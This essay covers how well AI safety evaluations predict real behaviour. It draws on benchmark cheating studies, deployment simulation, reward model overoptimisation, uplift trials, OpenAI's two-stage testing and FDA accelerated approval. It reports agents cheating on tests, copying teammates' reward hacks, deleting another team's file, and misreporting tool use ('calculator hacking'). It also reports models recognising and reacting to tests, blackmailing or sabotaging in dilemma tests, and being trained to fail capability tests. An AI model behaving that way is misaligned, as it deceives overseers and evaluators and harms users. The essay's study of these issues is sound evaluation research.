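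Cheating doesn't always raise a score. Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affected the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 26.1% when passes that involved cheating weren't counted. One model didn't cheat at all, while cheating inflated others' scores by up to five times. Multiplying every score by the ratio of the two averages, 0.63, would wrongly lower the score of the model that didn't cheat and leave the most inflated score about three times too high.

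Cheating is also hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If some models' cheating is harder to detect, even a separate correction for each model will be biased.

### The same model in a new setting

A model's error can change even if the model doesn't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of teammates who saw it cheated too. The habit carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with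 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that measures cheating in single agents and then deploys a team can't assume that the rate will stay the same.

Ordinary use also changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rates of many kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing forbidden content, varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes in users' requests may explain some of this variation, but OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time.

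The researchers used these conversations to build a more realistic test, which they call deployment simulation. They take a real conversation with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. The predicted rates differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75 when the test used recent conversations, and 2.44 when it used conversations from 2023 and 2024. Age may not be the only reason for the larger error, since the older conversations came from a public collection that users had agreed to contribute to in return for free access.

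### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked which came from evaluations. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test, because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar percentage of simulated deployments.

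A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much this affects results. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they reason about being tested, and that removing this reasoning can make such actions more common. A safety test would then make a model look safer than it is. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the opposite error is possible, because a model may misbehave if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In an experiment cited in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), more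 realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents to almost zero. The original tests therefore probably overstated the problem, although fewer nudges could reduce sabotage even in a model that never suspected a test.

Some evidence also suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In another study, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on what they believed about their situation. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

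Developers can measure how often a model's output mentions that it might be in a test, and compare the rate in tests with the rate in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model and finds similar rates, except in tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

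Tests that resemble real use seem to predict it better. Williams and colleagues looked at misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half between one model and the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. Models recognising that they are being tested may not be the main reason for the gap, because difficult prompts are also unrepresentative of ordinary use.

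Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error more to differences between the simulated and real software than to changes in what users asked. They found it only because they ran the same graders on real conversations after release.

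### Optimising for the proxy

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Tracking the effect with human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked them with the gold model.

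In the simplest method, called best-of-$n$, a chatbot writes $n$ answers and the small model picks its favourite. As $n$ grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The gold score closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the gold score, and $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. The improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing the best of 10 answers improves the gold score by 0.83, the best of 148 by 1.00, and the best of 60,000 by only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$,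 and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that heavy optimisation finds answers unlike those the small model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for instance, it may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Evaluators who had compared the two models only on ordinary answers would have found good agreement and missed this problem. Simple random errors in the small model can't explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus bell-shaped noise, picking the highest scores would partly mean picking lucky errors, so the answers would improve less than expected, but they would keep improving.

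Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, and fresh labels should too. The researchers' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on new labels for each round, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. They didn't test this prediction.

The curves may differ for human judgements, because they were measured against a gold model that had the same basic design as the models that imitated it. But the pattern doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too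 weak to do.

### Training on the test

Safety tests can lose their value in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

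Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which looked for it in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. After the training, a low score showed that the model behaved well in dilemmas of this kind, but was no longer good evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

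Training data that was less similar to the test worked better. The researchers had Claude generate conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. A high test score can therefore reflect a general or a narrow improvement, and you can't tell which from the test alone.

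The audits are automated simulations, so they are proxies too. They were useful here because they covered situations unlike the training dilemmas. If developers repeatedly chose training methods by audit score, they would gradually optimize for the audits as well.

### Can one uplift study cover later models?

Uplift studies take so long that newer models may replace the ones in the study before researchers publish the results. To make such a study useful for longer, SecureBio proposed "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark tasks based on where the study's participants failed. The name comes from vaccine research, where a *correlate of protection* is an easily measured immune response that predicts whether a vaccine will prevent disease.

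For example, if the model in the study failed to warn people about a common laboratory mistake, researchers could test whether a newer model gives the warning, even before its release. If they had uplift results for several models, they could also check whether larger differences on the benchmark went with larger differences in uplift, as drug researchers do when they measure a trial-level association.

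One reader replied to SecureBio's essay that a finding of uplift may not need an update. If a model helps novices, later models that are at least as capable presumably help too, and the remaining question is whether their safeguards prevent it. By the same reasoning, a finding of no uplift goes out of date quickly, because the next model may be good enough to help. Correlates would therefore be most useful after a study like Active Site's, which found no clear benefit.

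Another reader thought the idea promising but methodologically difficult. To apply it to Active Site's records, researchers would have to judge how many failures were due to bad advice, how often a newer model would have given better advice, and how often the participant would then have succeeded. Suppose bad advice caused 40% of failures, a newer model would correct 75% of it, and half of the people who got the better advice would succeed. Then 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15% of those who failed would have succeeded with the newer model. But if the three figures could be as low as 20%, 50% and 25%, or as high as 60%, 90% and 75%, the result could range from 2.5% to about 40%.

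Researchers can check the middle figure cheaply by giving participants' original questions to a newer model and having experts grade the replies. The other figures are harder to check. For example, two analyses of the same trial disagreed about the main reason people failed Active Site's DNA task. The second analyst concluded that case studies of mistakes newer models no longer make would be somewhat useful, even if nobody can use them to estimate uplift reliably.

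Like other proxies, correlates might also leave out something that matters, as the antibody markers did in the whooping cough trial. A new model might help novices in a way that no earlier model did, for example by watching them through a camera as they work, and tasks based on old written conversations wouldn't measure that help. SecureBio also warns that companies have an incentive to lower their scores on tests of dangerous abilities while the underlying abilities keep growing. A company could train its model to fail the published tasks without making it any less helpful to a novice.

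The first reader suggested a test that falls between a benchmark and a full laboratory trial. People would plan an experiment with or without a model's help, and a trusted practitioner would try out their written protocols in a laboratory. This would measure how people use the model's advice, and researchers could repeat it more often than a full trial. It would not show whether a novice could carry out the plan.

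## When should the expensive evaluation be run, and on which cases?

An expensive evaluation is worth running if its result could change a decision and the expected benefit of that change outweighs the expense of the evaluation and any delay it causes. Decision theorists call this expected benefit the *value of information*. An excellent trial can have no value in this sense if the people who commissioned it would have done the same thing whatever it found.

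### What a test result is worth

Suppose one new AI model in ten is dangerous unless its developer adds strong safeguards. A benchmark misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| Passed | 20 | 630 | 650 | 3% |

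More than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

Suppose that strong safeguards cost $10 million per model, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes $100 million of harm on average. Safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that a model is dangerous is above 10%. Without further evidence, the developer should add them to flagged models and release passed models without them.

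A perfect reference evaluation could change the decision on either a flagged or a passed model. A flagged model has a 77% chance of turning out to be safe, which would save the developer $10 million, so the evaluation is worth about $7.7 million. A passed model has a 3.1% chance of turning out to be dangerous. The developer would then spend $10 million to prevent $100 million of harm, a net gain of $90 million, so the evaluation is worth about $2.8 million. If the evaluation costs $5 million, the developer should run it only on flagged models.

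In general, if $p$ is the chance of danger, $C$ the cost of safeguards and $L$ the harm they prevent, a perfect test is worth

$$V = \begin{cases} p\,(L - C) & \text{if } p < C/L, \\ (1-p)\,C & \text{if } p \ge C/L. \end{cases}$$

The expensive test is most valuable at $p = C/L$, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. In this example, that is at 10%, where the test is worth $9 million. If the proxy results already indicate that danger is very likely or very unlikely, the expensive test probably won't change the developer's decision.

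Real tests also miss some dangerous models. A reference evaluation might never raise a false alarm but detect only half of them. If it finds nothing wrong with a flagged model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 23% to 13%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result, and the test could not change the decision. To do so, it would have to detect more than 62.5% of dangerous models. Many uplift studies may not be that sensitive. Active Site's study, for instance, would probably have missed a doubling of novices' success rate.

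Whether to run the expensive evaluation also depends on how much harm is possible. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk does far more harm than a false alarm. If the harm in the example were $10 billion instead of $100 million, safeguards would be worth their cost at a 0.1% chance of danger. The developer should then protect the models that passed as well, and a clean result could justify removing the safeguards only if the test detected about 97% of dangerous models. When safeguards are cheap compared with the possible harm, adding them is often better than paying for a trial first. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes taken a similar approach, treating models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

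### Money and time

SecureBio estimates that uplift studies cost far more than benchmarks. Luca Righetti's essay for METR suggests a smaller gap. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million for VCT, which tests virology, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

Benchmarks are cheap to rerun on new models, but Righetti points out that much of their value came from showing that models were still worse than experts, and models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to add another model once the participants are there. But splitting the same participants between more models makes each model's effect harder to detect.

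Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. AI companies also have little time, usually a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testers can do in that time. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. With OpenAI's separate screening software turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported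 this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

The versions with full safeguards had already refused, so the update strengthened a second line of defence. Still, a benchmark produced a result in four days and led to a change before release. A laboratory trial started the same day would have been more realistic but would have finished too late to affect the launch.

### Why some passed cases need the expensive test

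Evaluators introduce verification bias if they use the reference evaluation only on cases the proxy has flagged, which they will be tempted to do when their budget is limited. If they test all 350 flagged models in the example, they will find the 80 dangerous ones and learn that 23% of flagged models are dangerous. But the benchmark will seem to catch every dangerous model, because they tested only the models it flagged. Their results would be the same if it had missed 200 dangerous models instead of 20.

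To learn the miss rate, they have to test a random sample of the models that passed. Suppose they test 65 of the 650 and find two dangerous ones. If they just add these to the 80 they already knew about, the benchmark will seem to have caught 80 out of 82, or 98%. But they tested only one in ten of the models that passed, so each of the two stands for about ten. The benchmark therefore missed about 20 and caught 80 out of about 100, or about 80%.

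An estimate based on two cases is very rough. Allowing for chance in the sample, the benchmark could be catching anywhere from about 53% to 97% of dangerous models. The problem is worse for frontier AI because there are so few models. If companies released 20 a year, about 13 would pass the benchmark, and on average fewer than one of those would be dangerous. Even if evaluators ran the expensive evaluation on all 13, they would usually find no dangerous models and still know little about the miss rate.

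Evaluators can get more data by sampling units smaller than a whole model, such as individual answers. Experts could review a random sample of the answers that an automated grader marked as harmless. This would show how often the grader misses useful advice, though not whether a novice could act on it. Some random testing of whole models would still be worthwhile, because a developer could otherwise avoid the deeper test by training a model to score just below the threshold.

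### OpenAI's two-stage scheme

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

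OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two kinds of capability test. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated proxies, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached one of the framework's capability levels. "Deep Dives" gather further evidence to check the automated results, and can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent model improvements, and that deep dives would ensure those tests were "measuring the right things".

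Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests before release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a level, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the group decides a model needs deeper testing, OpenAI will involve outside evaluators "when available and feasible".

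The framework's introduction mentions periodic deep dives, but its procedure for assessing models sets no timetable and doesn't require the group to pick any models at random. If a model scores below all the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI could therefore run deep dives mainly on models with high or ambiguous scores, which would reveal little about how often the automated tests miss a dangerous model.

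OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 are an example of this scheme. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results and expert assessments led the company to conclude on 6 August that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It continued testing the model but paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

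OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards (the date is from OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

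The deeper tests took less than four weeks, partly because experts could try Astra on real software without recruiting and training novices. OpenAI had also tightened security before it had a firm answer, so a delay would have done less harm. But the first tests had flagged Astra, so the episode is not evidence about models that pass them.

OpenAI has kept the two stages so far. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets new laws, still describes automated "scalable evaluations" as proxies and lists expert testing and "resource-intensive third party evaluations" as ways to check them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses that framework's High and Critical levels.

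Outside testers may also get more time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could in principle start work before a model is finished.

### Releasing first and testing later

Righetti accepts that companies can't run a long trial before every release, so he proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, each covering several models. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still reliable. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could also run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

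Under this plan, people would use some models for months before a trial could reveal a problem, so Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can meaningfully reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the company can't undo the release, if the possible harm in the meantime is too great, or if the next trial is too far away.

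The earlier example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm, spread evenly over two years. The developer releases a model that passed the benchmark and runs a perfect trial during the first six months. If the model is dangerous, it has already done $25 million of harm, but the developer can spend $10 million on safeguards to prevent the other $75 million, a net saving of $65 million. With a 3.1% chance of danger, the trial is worth about $2 million, slightly more than Active Site's cost.

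Running the trial before release would also prevent the first $25 million of harm, but that adds only about $0.8 million to the trial's expected value. Delaying a popular model for six months would probably cost its developer far more. But if anyone can download the model, the developer can't add safeguards to the copies people already have. A trial after release then can't prevent any of that model's harm, so the trial has to happen before release to affect the decision.

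Even two trials a year would leave long gaps. If each took three months, a model released just after one began might not have a result for nine months. Safeguards take time to build as well, and Righetti notes that recent software for blocking requests about weapons probably took teams of engineers months. He wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, and to consider in advance which results would make them switch the safeguards on.

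### What happened when drug regulators tried it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a similar system since 1992. Under *accelerated approval*, it lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. If the trial doesn't show a benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

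*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had judged the benefit verified for 51 uses, 16 had been withdrawn, and results were still pending for the other 23. Only 27 of the 90 had evidence that patients lived longer.

Even verification often didn't involve survival, the target outcome. Of the 51 verified uses, 25 had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA again used surrogate endpoints to convert the other 26 to full approval. Some of those drugs may help patients in other ways, such as by delaying symptoms, but a second surrogate can't show whether the first one predicted survival.

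Naci and colleagues also estimated the benefit and cost of early access for people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received these drugs before the FDA had made a final decision or the study period ended. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year gained. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Nearly half of the patients took drugs for uses that didn't extend life, and 17% took them for uses later withdrawn.

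Acting on a surrogate therefore had real but very uneven benefits. A patient with advanced cancer may die before a confirmatory trial ends, and accelerated approval has made important drugs available about three years sooner. Always requiring survival data first would have delayed the three most valuable approvals along with all the ineffective ones.

Faster follow-up would have kept much of the benefit at a lower cost. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the estimated cost per year of life fell by about a third, to $179,000. The breast cancer drugs show why. Final decisions took an average of 16 months for uses with a survival benefit and 36 months for those without one, so patients spent longer taking the drugs that helped least.

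Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to bring full approval sooner. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that later received full approval. Full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Some of the difference may be because companies start trials sooner for their most promising drugs. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval.

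The same pattern appears among withdrawn indications. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025), withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when a confirmatory trial had already started and 7.3 years when it hadn't. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because there were no confirmatory data.

The early evidence also partly indicated which drugs most needed checking. Drug uses whose first trials scored low on a standard scale of clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. A regulator could therefore set the shortest deadlines for the drugs with the weakest early evidence.

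Without firm deadlines, a provisional approval can last for years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) looked at approvals based on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025, 67 of 161 such approvals in the United States and 78 of 105 in China were still unverified. China's share is higher partly because its programme is new, with many approvals dating from 2020 or later.

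If AI developers release a model first and test it later, many users may have moved to a newer model by the time the trial ends. Developers would then need something like SecureBio's correlates of uplift to apply the result to the newer model. Drug companies don't have this problem because a drug stays the same during its confirmatory trial, so even a late result applies to what patients are taking.
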